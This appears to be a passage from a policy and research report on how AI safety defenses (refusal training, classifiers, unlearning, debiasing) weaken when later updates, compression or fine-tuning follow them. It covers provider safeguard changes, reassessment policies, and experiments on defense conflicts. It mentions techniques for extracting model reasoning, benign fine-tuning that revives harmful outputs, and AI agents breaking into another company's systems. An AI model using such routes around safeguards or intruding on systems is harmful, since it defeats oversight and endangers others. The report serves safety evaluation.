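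In August Anthropic loosened another classifier. At launch, Fable 5 had blocked almost all questions about biology, including many about ordinary health problems. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment, produced new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier. In tests, the number of biology requests going to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent. Requests on subjects with both helpful and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology, still went to the weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

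An 85 percent drop means that the classifier blocks much less, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful content, but gives no rate. That rate matters most for a test of sequential composition, because it would show whether fixing over-refusal had weakened the original protection.

### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

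On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the two have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to the public, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is limited to approved people and organizations. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes separate access programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Approved biologists, for example, can use Mythos 5.1 for research that Fable 5.1 would redirect to an Opus model, while the other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic can therefore change what a customer may do by changing the customer's access, without retraining the model.

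The release also reversed part of an earlier restriction. In June, Anthropic had trained a classifier to block a technique that got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, though it still routes exploit-writing requests to an Opus model. If a tester scored both versions on the behavior that the June classifier targeted, the later one might look like a regression. But Anthropic made the change deliberately, because defenders also need to find vulnerabilities to fix them. To compare versions fairly, testers have to distinguish a failed safeguard from a change in the provider's policy.

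The same problem affects measures of over-refusal. Anthropic says Claude Code users can expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the drop comes from allowing vulnerability searches, so the figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifiers have become.

The system card also reports changes that no particular safeguard explains. In tests with one request at a time, the model gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own website, safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of such requests, so a runtime layer made up for a weakness in the model itself. Another company's product wouldn't get this benefit unless it used similar instructions. The model also cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, though it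 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit limits set by users. The models differ in many ways, so these comparisons can't show that one defense undid another.

Providers added some safeguards to meet outside demands or to close a loophole. Anthropic had signed an EU code of practice that required it to watermark the text of models released after August 2, 2026, so Fable 5.1 adds a watermark that readers cannot see. The company also stopped new API accounts from editing Claude's earlier messages while keeping the record of its reasoning, because people had used such edits to extract the reasoning and train other models on it. Existing accounts can still make these edits for now, so customers of the same model can be subject to different safeguards at the same time.

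### Whether providers train on top of the released model

Let M1 be the released model and B the pretrained model from which its post-training began. A provider could train M1 further, as Meng and colleagues did in their experiment, or keep M1 and change the prompts, classifiers, routing or access around it. It could also go back to B and repeat the post-training, T, with both the old goals and the new ones:

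M2 = T(B, old goals + new goals)

The best-documented changes are around the model. Anthropic describes adding a classifier to Fable 5, retraining another, and changing who may use which version. OpenAI describes prompt changes, rerouting, and a return to an older checkpoint. These accounts support the broader claim behind research on sequences of safety interventions, that providers change safeguards repeatedly after release, but they don't show that each change is another round of training on the released weights.

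There is much less evidence about updates to the weights. OpenAI writes that each major update to GPT-4o "involves new post-training", and it describes post-training as a process that starts from a pretrained base model. Together, these statements suggest that OpenAI went back to B, or a similar model, for each update. But OpenAI never says so explicitly, and the second statement may only be a general explanation of post-training.

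The other accounts are even less specific. For the October 2025 update, OpenAI says that it post-trained the model but not which checkpoint it started from. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic calls it a new language model and describes pretraining followed by post-training, but doesn't say whether it reused any of Fable 5's weights. In these accounts, neither company says how much of the old safety data it used in the new run, which could matter as much as the starting point. A provider that trains M1 further while mixing in all its old refusal data may protect refusals better than one that starts from B and leaves some of the data out.

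A model can also inherit a trait without inheriting any weights. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, earlier training had rewarded such words, models then used them more often in their answers, and some of those answers became training data. Going back to B would not have removed the habit, because the new model's training data included the old model's writing. A weakness in refusals could in principle spread the same way. Careful filtering would reduce the risk only if the engineers already knew what to look for.

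If providers repeat post-training with combined goals, they are using a form of joint training, so the regression rates from sequential experiments may not apply to them. The GPT-4o case suggests that old protections can still weaken, since a new reward can reduce the influence of an old one. Experiments with stacked defenses cannot show how often this happens.

The regression formula works however the provider made M2, and providers may already have suitable checkpoints. Anthropic's system card describes saved snapshots from different points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which might stand in for M0. According to the card, outside evaluators may also test versions with and without harmlessness training. A provider could publish a regression rate for each update without revealing how it trained the model, although the rate would not show which change caused the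 regression.

Companies that build on models with public weights seem more likely than the original developers to train the released model further. They usually lack the developer's safety data and cannot repeat the full post-training. To debias a downloaded chat model or make it forget something, they will probably start from the checkpoint they downloaded. The setup of Meng and colleagues therefore looks more realistic for these companies than for OpenAI or Anthropic, though this inference is based on practical constraints rather than a survey of what companies do.

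### Data removal

Meng and colleagues cite requests to remove private or proprietary data as one reason to patch a model, but they give no example of a provider unlearning data in a released model. The OpenAI and Anthropic updates above don't involve unlearning either. Those updates dealt mainly with other problems, so they are weak evidence of how the companies handle deletion requests.

A model can also protect privacy by refusing to reveal personal data. In OpenAI's October 2025 comparison, the score on a personal data test rose from 0.876 to 0.908. The test measures whether the model produces content that OpenAI's policies forbid, so a model can pass by refusing to give a man's address. The address would stay in the weights, as it would with a filter on his name, so a provider could report better privacy scores without removing any personal data from the model.

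Anthropic's products suggest a commercial reason to prefer classifiers over unlearning for dangerous knowledge. Anthropic wants approved biologists to use abilities that it withholds from the public, but Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share weights, so unlearning would remove the knowledge from both. A classifier lets the company block a request from one customer and answer the same request from another. This reason doesn't apply to the man who wants his personal details deleted, because he presumably wants them withheld from every customer.

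## What has to be retested when a model changes

After changing a model, a provider can rerun all, some or none of its earlier safety tests. The decision depends partly on written rules about which changes call for a new assessment. Three companies have published their own rules, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All three deal with extreme harm, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. OpenAI's threshold is death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A leaked home address or a stereotyped answer falls far below that, so two of the three risks that Meng and colleagues measured are outside these policies.

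| Policy | What leads to a new assessment | What the company assesses | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The calendar, or a public release significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has publicly analyzed | Capabilities, alignment, safeguards and remaining risk | Every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for much stronger models |
| OpenAI | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold not addressed by an existing safeguards report | Capabilities and, above the threshold, safeguards | Before deployment |
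| Google DeepMind | A first external release, or a later version whose new capabilities could undermine the case for accepting its risks | Capabilities and, above a threshold, safeguards | Before the first external release, with a lighter check after post-training runs |

### Triggers based on capability

Google DeepMind gives the most detailed procedure for later versions. When a post-training run ends, staff review various checkpoints for a material change in capability, looking at the model's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They compare each checkpoint with the last one that had a full assessment, which may be several versions old, so small gains add up. If three updates each add 2 points to a benchmark score, the third model is 6 points above the fully assessed one, though only 2 above the version before it. Google does a new full assessment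 only if the gain is material and it believes the gain could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

This procedure is designed to catch rising capability, and a defense conflict need not involve any. Write C for a model's capability. Google's check looks at

C(M2) − C(Mk)

where Mk is the last fully assessed checkpoint. S1, the first defense's target risk, can rise while C stays the same or falls. Suppose unlearning made a frontier model give more harmful answers, as it did with the small Llama model. The unlearning would have taught the model nothing new, so the check would find no gain and call for no further assessment. Google has a separate process for reviewing the safeguards of models that reach its thresholds, and other safety practices for lesser risks, so staff could still discover the problem. The capability check would just give them no reason to look.

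OpenAI's framework has a similar trigger: it covers incremental updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A footnote adds that a model fine-tuned from one below the "High" capability threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This exemption is defensible. If M1 could not give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon even with its refusals removed, weaker refusals in M2 don't create that danger unless the update also makes the model more capable.

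The argument fails for models above the threshold, because their safety does depend on safeguards. For these models, OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. But OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so most deployments should need few new ones and little new stress-testing. Reuse is fairly safe for a filter that reads only the user's request, because changing the model's weights doesn't change the filter. Reuse is riskier for refusals that depend on the weights, because a report based on tests of M1 may describe refusals that M2 no longer makes.

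OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected, but someone first has to obtain that evidence, through a test or after an incident.

More frequent capability testing would not solve the problem either. OpenAI runs these tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, because it wants to know what an attacker could extract after defeating the refusals. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it means the tests do not cover the refusals, which a later patch might damage. If an update halved the model's refusal rate on dangerous requests, the capability score could stay the same.

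### Anthropic's calendar

Anthropic once had a rule that counted small updates together. Under its October 2024 policy, it made a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements, so many minor changes could lead to a full assessment even if none would have done so alone. The interval had previously been three months (Anthropic, 2026), but Anthropic lengthened it because the shorter one had pushed teams toward frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones. Here too, the purpose was to find new capabilities, not lost protections.

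The current policy has no such trigger. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it offers publicly on a chosen date. For each model, the report has to describe the safeguards and discuss their effectiveness, so a weakened safeguard is within its scope whatever the cause. This is an advantage over a trigger based on capability.

The drawback is delay, because the coverage date can be up to 30 days before publication and the next report can come six months later. If a patch made just after the coverage date weakened a safeguard, about seven months could pass before a Risk Report had to cover it. Anthropic publishes system cards (the reports that accompany new models) more often, but a patch to an existing model may not have one. The company also says it will probably analyze similar models together, which could make differences between them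 harder to see.

Two of Anthropic's commitments come closer to a rule against regression. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company will either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy changes, and it says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. For chemical and biological weapons, it goes further and promises to maintain or improve a set of protections called ASL-3, including classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which were early filters for dangerous content.

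That promise sets a minimum, which commits the provider to more than a promise of adequate protection would, but protection can still weaken without falling below the minimum. Suppose the first classifier blocked 90 percent of dangerous requests in some test, a later one blocked 98 percent, and a patch then lowered the figure to 92 percent. The protection would still exceed the original standard, but three quarters of the improvement would be gone.

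### Whether the policies describe patching

Meng and colleagues cite the three policies as explicitly acknowledging incremental patching. The current versions do support updating safeguards as capabilities and risks change.

Google and OpenAI both plan for successive changes to a model's weights, but this is only limited evidence that providers routinely add a new defense by training an already defended model. Google checks models after post-training runs, and OpenAI introduced faster automated evaluations because it was improving models more often, sometimes without major new training runs. Both companies are concerned that an update might make the model more capable. Google also lists safety fine-tuning among its safeguards. This could involve training a released model further, but it is one example in a list and doesn't show that the practice is usual.

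The clearest description of patching concerns filters. In plans published in 2024, Anthropic said it would respond to new jailbreaks by rapidly retraining, validating and testing its classifiers, and would adjust the model's prompt if a patch could not be ready immediately. Both are repeated safety interventions, but neither changes the main model's weights. The three policies don't describe the sequence that Meng and colleagues tested, in which unlearning or debiasing follows safety training, as a standard procedure, though companies may still use it.

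### European and Californian rules

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the most capable models. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says companies following the Code must carry out its risk management process at major deployment decisions, such as before releasing a new model or significantly updating an existing one. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a cycle of lighter evaluations at suitable points, a full assessment before release, monitoring afterwards, and another full assessment before the company updates its Model Report, the document that sets out a model's risks.

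A full assessment is more likely than a capability check to find a lost protection because it also covers safeguards. Its usefulness depends largely on which updates count as significant. A large post-training run probably would, but a short unlearning run to delete one man's details might not, even if it weakened refusals. The company would need to measure an update's side effects to know how significant it was.

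The results may also remain unpublished. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies should publish high-level summaries of their model reports when this is needed to reduce risk, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". Regulators might therefore learn of a regression that outside researchers could not see.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also covers some updates. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also explain in their own frameworks how they determine whether a modification is substantial, so they largely decide which updates require a report.

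OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to both the Californian law and the European Code. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. OpenAI says it records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. If the reasoning relied on the model's refusals, OpenAI could usefully list any further training of the weights as such a condition, so that each new patch would be a reason to test the refusals again.

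### What a comparison between versions can show

Providers sometimes publish more than these policies require. OpenAI's addendum for GPT-5 Instant compared the October 2025 version with its predecessor in several categories, such as emotional reliance and hate, that fall outside the Preparedness Framework's tracked risks (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement). Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 instead compared the model with several recent Claude models. That gives a broader view of the new model's behavior, but a comparison with the immediate predecessor better shows what one update changed.

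Even a direct comparison can miss a small regression if the test is too short. In OpenAI's addendum, the share of acceptable answers on extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. If each version answered n separate prompts, the standard error of the difference would be

√[(0.933 × 0.067 + 0.925 × 0.075) / n]

or about 0.36/√n. By the usual statistical standard, a difference has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A fall of 0.008 reaches that level at about 7,900 prompts per version. The rise of 0.032 in the personal data score needs only about 720.

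A test with 1,000 prompts per category could therefore confirm the gain in privacy and leave the loss on extremism indistinguishable from noise. Testers can use somewhat fewer prompts if they give both versions the same ones and count how many results changed. But an update usually aims for a large improvement in its target risk, while its side effects may be small and spread over many others, so a test with enough prompts to show that a patch works may have far too few to show that it did no harm elsewhere. The loss on extremism isn't necessarily trivial, since unacceptable answers rose by about 12 percent relative to their earlier level.

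The choice of baseline matters for safety scores as it does for capability. If each of five updates lowered a safety score by 0.008, comparing each model with its predecessor would show only drops small enough to dismiss, but the total loss would be 0.04. Google's practice of measuring from the last fully assessed checkpoint would reveal this loss if Google also applied it to safety scores.

### Adequate protection and preserved protection

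None of the three company policies appears to require a provider to repeat the tests an earlier defense passed after every later intervention and show that the results still hold. The European and Californian rules apply to significant or substantial changes and focus on severe risks. When these rules require a test of safeguards, the question is usually whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

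A model can pass a test with a fixed threshold after losing much of its protection. Suppose a company requires its model to block at least 95 percent of dangerous requests. The model blocks 99 percent at release and 96 percent after a patch. It still passes, but four times as many dangerous requests get through. Unless the company compares the two versions, it won't learn that the patch caused this, and the next patch will start one percentage point above the threshold instead of four.

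There are good reasons to regulate the risk that remains after a model changes rather than forbid every decline in safety. People care about how dangerous the system is now, and a ban on all regressions would block sensible changes, such as Anthropic's loosening of Fable 5's biology classifier. But a company can make such trade-offs knowingly only if it has measured both versions, so it should test for regressions even if some are allowed.

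OpenAI's safety rules have been changing since its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or reached the framework's critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. At each stage, staff evaluate both the model and its safeguards, and judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

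Evaluating protections together is better than assuming that those that pass separate tests will also work in combination. If unlearning had weakened a model's refusals before one of these reviews, reviewers could find that the whole system was no longer safe enough. But the review stages run from development to public release, and most of the patches in question come later. To cover those patches, OpenAI would need to repeat the review with each update and compare the result with the previous one.

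## Experiments on side effects and on stacked model changes

Several experiments on models with public weights come close to testing two defenses in a row. In some, researchers apply one defense and then measure risks it does not target. In others, they apply several changes one after another, but either most of the changes are not defenses or all of them remove data from the model.

### One defense, nine risks

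For *From Defender to Devil?*, Meng, Cong and colleagues built CrossRiskEval, a framework for measuring the side effects of a single defense. They collected 14 defended models that other researchers had released, covering 12 defense methods, and compared each with the model it came from. They scored nine risks, with higher scores meaning more risk:

| Area | Risk | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
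| Safety | Toxicity | Writing hateful or otherwise toxic text |
| Safety | Misuse | Failing to refuse harmful instructions |
| Safety | Exaggerated safety | Refusing harmless requests |
| Fairness | Bias recognition | Confusing stereotyped and anti-stereotyped statements |
| Fairness | Bias agreement | Agreeing with stereotyped statements |
| Fairness | Bias query | Failing to refuse questions that contain a stereotype |
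| Privacy | Privacy agreement | Judging privacy violations differently from people |
| Privacy | Privacy query | Failing to refuse requests for private information |
| Privacy | Privacy leakage | Reciting real email addresses from the Enron company's emails |

They ran each test five times before the defense and five times after it, with different random seeds. The relative change rate (RCR) compares the averages:

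RCR = (average after − average before) / average before × 100%

A t-test then estimates the probability that a gap that large would appear by chance, given how much the runs vary. If the probability is below 5 percent, a rise in risk counts as a conflict and a fall counts as a synergy. Any other result counts as neutral.

In the earlier hypothetical, unlearning raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.20 to 0.30, which gives that step an RCR of +50 percent and a Relative Regression Rate of 0.25. RCR is calculated without the rate of 0.60 from before the refusal training, so it can't measure how much of that training's benefit was lost.

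The paper reports 84 changes in risks outside the area that a defense targeted. Of these, 53 are conflicts, 10 are synergies and 21 are neutral.

| Target of the defense | Area of the side effect | Conflict | Synergy | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Privacy | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Safety | Fairness | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Fairness | Safety | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Fairness | Privacy | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Privacy | Safety | 8 | 1 | 6 |
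| Privacy | Fairness | 8 | 2 | 5 |

Fairness defenses had the most consistent side effects, worsening every privacy score. A Mistral model debiased with DPO leaked 71 percent more email addresses. DAMA, which edits weights linked to gender stereotypes, raised misuse by 72 percent in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and by 62 percent in the 13-billion-parameter one. The two models also refused more harmless requests, by 20 and 16 percent respectively. They had become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which a general shift toward caution or compliance would not explain.

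Safety defenses often improved one privacy score while worsening another. After unlearning with RMU, the Zephyr model's rate of failing to refuse requests for private information fell by 37 percent, but the model leaked 27 percent more email addresses. A tester who only asked the model for private information would have concluded that privacy had improved.

The privacy defenses included four kinds of unlearning. These changed misuse by −0.5 to +8 percent, but three of them raised over-refusal by 42 to 100 percent. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record, raised misuse by 45 percent.

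### Asymmetry between risks

Defending against one risk can reduce another, even if defending against that second risk does harm. On the same Llama 2 model, training against toxic output lowered two of the three fairness risks and left the third unchanged, while debiasing with DAMA increased misuse and over-refusal.

Meng, Cong and colleagues tested whether these asymmetries were limited to the released models by applying NPO, RMU, Unbias and task-vector editing to two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The debiasing methods again tended to raise privacy risks. On Gemma, Unbias raised the privacy agreement risk by 98 percent. They conclude that privacy defenses may have negligible effects on fairness or even improve it. Results from the released models only partly support this, since privacy defenses worsened 8 of those models' 15 fairness scores.

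CrossRiskEval measured whether debiasing made a model leak more of what it had memorized. It did not test whether debiasing brought back private data the model had already unlearned, so its results don't establish that debiasing should come before unlearning, even though debiasing appears to be the more disruptive step. Testing the order requires a second defense, and ConflictEval, a later framework, adds one by evaluating defenses in ordered pairs.

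### How much weight the conflicts can bear

The number of conflicts is a poor guide to their size. In multiple-choice and judgment tasks, the model always picked its most probable next word, so five runs should give nearly identical scores and even a tiny change can pass the t-test. RMU's effect on bias recognition in Zephyr counts as a conflict, though the risk rose by less than 1 percent. An unlearning method that raised toxicity by 34 percent counts as neutral, because the toxicity test used ordinary random sampling. Repeating a test with new seeds also doesn't show whether the result would hold for different prompts.

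Relative changes can be hard to interpret without the raw scores. A 71 percent rise in leakage could mean an increase from 1 to 1.7 percent of answers or from 30 to 51 percent. The formula has no upper limit, but no rise in the tables exceeds 100 percent and four are exactly 100 percent, which suggests that the reported values were capped and that some of the real increases were larger.

CrossRiskEval's "conflict" is also broader than a defense conflict as defined earlier, because it doesn't require the defense to succeed at its own task. The four unlearned models come closest to a sequence of safety interventions, since they were built from the chat version of Llama 2, which already had safety training. Misuse rose in three of them and fell slightly in the fourth, but a Relative Regression Rate can't be calculated without scores from before the safety training.

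The experiments give good reason to expect problems when defenses are applied in sequence. If a defense added to an ordinary model often worsens other risks, it could plausibly do the same after an earlier defense has lowered them. Meng, Cong and colleagues trace the side effects to neurons that push two risks in opposite directions, but that explanation also comes from models with one added defense.

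### Editing, compression and unlearning

Kolbeinsson and colleagues did apply changes in sequence, and they tested each pair in both orders. They used three kinds of change, mainly on Llama-3 8B:

- Knowledge editing changes the model's answers to particular factual questions.
- Compression makes the model cheaper to run, either by setting some weights to zero (pruning) or by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantization).
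- Unlearning here targets hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security.

For unlearning, the score is accuracy on the WMDP benchmark's four-choice questions. Guessing gives 0.25, so that is the ideal result after unlearning.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues define two metrics for a pair of changes, A and B. Let κ(A, B) be the score on one goal after A and then B, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better. For a single choice of settings, the metrics are

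order-free error = 1 − max[κ(A, B), κ(B, A)]

order sensitivity = |κ(A, B) − κ(B, A)|

Order-free error is the gap between the better order's score and a perfect score. Order sensitivity is defined as before. When the experimenters vary a setting, such as the share of weights to prune, order-free error becomes the area above two curves and order sensitivity becomes the area between them.

The paper defines order-free error inconsistently. The text describes it as the area above the *maximum* of the two curves, but the printed formula takes the minimum, which would measure the worse order. The tables use the maximum. When an editing method called MEMIT was combined with a pruning method called Wanda, edit success was 0.70 with editing first and 0.95 with pruning first. The table lists an error of 0.05, which matches the maximum, while the minimum would give 0.30.

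Order-free error is most useful to someone who can choose the order. A company that receives a deletion request after releasing its model can't unlearn the data first. It needs the score for the order it will use, which may be much worse. Order sensitivity can also mislead, because it is zero when both orders fail equally.

### What later changes undid

The table gives some results for Llama-3 8B. Before any changes, edit success was 0.02 and WMDP accuracy was 0.58. Higher edit success is better, while lower WMDP accuracy means more successful unlearning. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, GPTQ is a quantization method, and gradient difference is an unlearning method that trains the model to predict hazardous text less well while training it normally on other text.

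| First change | Second change | Score | After first | After both | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT edits | Wanda, 25% pruned | Edit success | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| LoRA edits | GPTQ, 4 bits | Edit success | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| RMU | GPTQ, 4 bits | WMDP accuracy | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Gradient difference | Wanda, 25% pruned | WMDP accuracy | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Gradient difference | LoRA edits | WMDP accuracy | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

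Compressing an edited model often damaged the edits. Quantizing with GPTQ after editing with LoRA reversed about 43 percent of what the edits had achieved. Quantizing before editing was even worse, because the edits then mostly failed. With Wanda, pruning before editing worked better than pruning afterward, so no single order suits every compression method.

Unlearning was often less effective on a compressed model. RMU lowered WMDP accuracy from 0.58 to 0.29 on the original model, but only from 0.56 to 0.45 on the model compressed with GPTQ, which the experimenters decompressed for unlearning and then compressed again. No earlier protection was lost, so this is not a regression, but a test on the uncompressed model would not have revealed the smaller gain.

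Compression could also bring back hazardous knowledge. Unlearning with gradient difference lowered WMDP accuracy to 0.26, almost the level of guessing. Pruning 25 percent of the weights afterward raised it to 0.35, and pruning 45 percent raised it to 0.46. Pruning cannot add knowledge to a model, so much of the knowledge was probably still in the weights after unlearning.

The result for gradient difference followed by LoRA edits looks most like a defense conflict. The edits concerned facts unrelated to the hazardous material, and they succeeded completely. Yet WMDP accuracy rose from 0.26 to 0.54, which gives a Relative Regression Rate of

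(0.54 − 0.26) / (0.58 − 0.26) = 0.88

Kolbeinsson and colleagues write that editing did not disrupt forgetting, except with one poor unlearning method. LoRA editing after gradient difference is another exception. The problem seems specific to this combination, since the same LoRA edits left accuracy at 0.29 after RMU, and the other two editing methods left it at 0.28 and 0.29 after gradient difference.

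### Why general accuracy missed the damage

Providers and researchers often use MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, to check whether a change has harmed a model. MMLU accuracy was 0.59 whether MEMIT or Wanda was applied first, but edit success differed by about 0.24 between the two orders.

In other cases the less safe model scored higher on MMLU. The model scored 0.58 when GPTQ came before RMU and 0.53 in the opposite order, but it kept far more hazardous knowledge with GPTQ first. The LoRA edits that undid gradient difference raised MMLU from 0.52 to 0.59, so an engineer looking only at MMLU would have thought they had repaired the model. The edits seem to have restored some of the useful knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, along with the hazardous knowledge.

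### How far the results carry over

The difference of 0.24 for MEMIT and Wanda fell to about 0.05 on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3 8B, 0.01 on Yi 1.5 9B Chat and zero on Mistral 7B Instruct. Even on the original model the pattern was uneven, since pruning 35 percent of the weights after editing did less damage than pruning 25 percent. RMU combined with Wanda or with the quantization method AWQ had low order sensitivity on both Llama and Mistral, but the comparison across models left out GPTQ, which had interfered much more with RMU.

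Kolbeinsson and colleagues also applied MEMIT, RMU and Wanda together in all six orders. On the instruction-tuned Llama, WMDP accuracy ranged from 0.26 to 0.35 and edit success from 0.75 to 0.99, while MMLU varied by only 5 percentage points. The 0.99 may be a copying error, because both editing scores for that sequence match those for the same model without the unlearning step. Without that value, edit success still ranged from 0.75 to 0.95, so order mattered a good deal.

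These are real sequences, and they show that a successful later change can undo an earlier safety intervention. We can't tell from them how often a second *defense* does so, because most of the changes weren't defenses and none of the scores measures refusals, leaks of personal data or stereotyping. Compression still matters for safety because, according to Kolbeinsson and colleagues, it is nearly universal in deployed models. A provider that tests a full-size model and then serves a compressed one has not tested the last step of its sequence.

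### Repeated removal requests

A company may receive deletion requests one after another. Research on continual unlearning studies such series of requests, and MUSE's sustainability test measures how well a method works as they accumulate. *FIT to Forget* (2026) reports results for Llama-3-8B with gradient ascent, a crude method that runs training backwards. A single removal had little effect on the model, but after 25 in a row, accuracy had fallen sharply on both the text to forget and the text to keep, so the model had lost much of its general ability as well as the requested information.

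Successive removals can do more damage than separate removals combined. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares unlearning several sets of data one after another with unlearning each set from a fresh model. At similar levels of forgetting, continual unlearning reduced the model's usefulness more, and the loss grew with each step, which the paper calls cascading degradation. Removal requests often concern similar content, so the first removal may already have weakened the model's memory of the material in the second request. Training just as hard again changes the model more than necessary and damages other abilities.

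A later deletion can also disturb an earlier one. In *Forgetting-MarI* (2025), researchers unlearned three portions of text in turn, each time starting from the model that the previous removal had produced. After each step they tested the portions already removed, which shows whether earlier removals survive later ones. Only the paper's own method preserved earlier forgetting while keeping the model useful and its other knowledge intact. The other methods could have failed on usefulness or other knowledge alone, so this result doesn't show that removed text often came back.

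*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) also points out that each new deletion has to preserve the effect of earlier ones without access to the data they targeted. If the company has erased the man's details from its own records, it can't include them in the next training run, and it may be unable to test whether the model has started reciting them again. To check, it would have to keep some of the information it had promised to delete, or find a test that doesn't need it.

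The paper also reports that two earlier methods for continual unlearning, including the one built to address cascading degradation, did not maintain both forgetting and usefulness as unlearning requests accumulated. Its own method did better on TOFU and another benchmark, though that result comes from the method's developers.

As in MUSE, every step in these sequences has the same goal. Removing a second person's data may change the model in much the same way as removing the first person's. Debiasing might change it quite differently, so good results on a hundred deletions would not show that the data stays deleted after debiasing.

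### Persistence without a second defense

*ShieldBench* is a benchmark for how well safety interventions persist. It tests six ways of editing a model's weights, including subtracting a task vector, on several open models with harmful prompts from HarmBench and other collections. The abstract describes persistence under realistic use, particularly under different ways of choosing words.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next word. Sampling, which deployed models often use, draws the next word at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose a weight edit makes a refusal the most likely answer but leaves a harmful answer with a 2 percent probability. Sampling would produce the harmful answer about once in every 50 attempts, but greedy decoding would never produce it, so testers who used only greedy decoding could miss a regression.

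*ShieldBench* attributes differences in how well edits persist to the geometry of the weight changes, meaning roughly their directions and how they relate to the rest of the model. That geometry might help predict which edits would survive another defense. But changing how a model picks words doesn't alter its weights, so an edit could persist when the sampling method changes and still fail after further training.

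Ordinary fine-tuning does change the weights, and researchers have known since 2023 that training a safe chat model further on harmless data can weaken its refusals. In 2025, *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* still described safety training as brittle and noted that even benign fine-tuning can bring back harmful behavior. Deliberately removing refusals on one topic can also weaken refusals well beyond that topic. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, a Mistral model's refusals in a bias test fell from 96.5 to 39.5 percent.

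*LLM Safety Alignment*, an unreviewed project page, gives a small example of fine-tuning on harmless data followed by attempts at repair. Its developer trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on medical exam questions. The model's medical answers became much closer to the reference answers, but its unsafe answers on a set of 550 prompts rose from 26 to 117. The developer then tried seven repairs. The only one that helped adjusted the model's internal representations as it ran, without changing the weights, and it still left 104 unsafe answers. That drop of 13 is about one standard error if the answers are treated as independent, so even this repair may not have worked.

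These results suggest that experiments on two defenses need a control. Suppose refusals weaken after a company makes a model unlearn some private text. The unlearning itself could be the cause, or almost any further training could have had the same effect. To find out, the company could train another copy of M1 on harmless text, with the same number of steps and the same learning rate, and then test both models. If refusals weakened equally in both, a different unlearning method might not help much, and mixing old refusal data into the unlearning training would be the better remedy.

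## Experiments on ordered pairs of safety defenses

Meng and colleagues built ConflictEval, the framework used in *Defenses at Odds*, to test whether a defense against one risk survives a later defense against another. Studies of side effects and model editing leave this question open.

The study appeared in May 2026, and a revised version followed on September 30. The total number of conflicts barely changed, but several individual results changed a great deal, including the most alarming ones.

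### How the experiment works

The six models are a small and a large one from each of three families: Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 7B, and Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The defenses are DPO and CAT against harmful answers, NPO and RMU against leaked text, and Unbias and task-vector editing (TV) against stereotyping. Pairing defenses for different risks, in both orders and on all six models, gives the 144 pairs.

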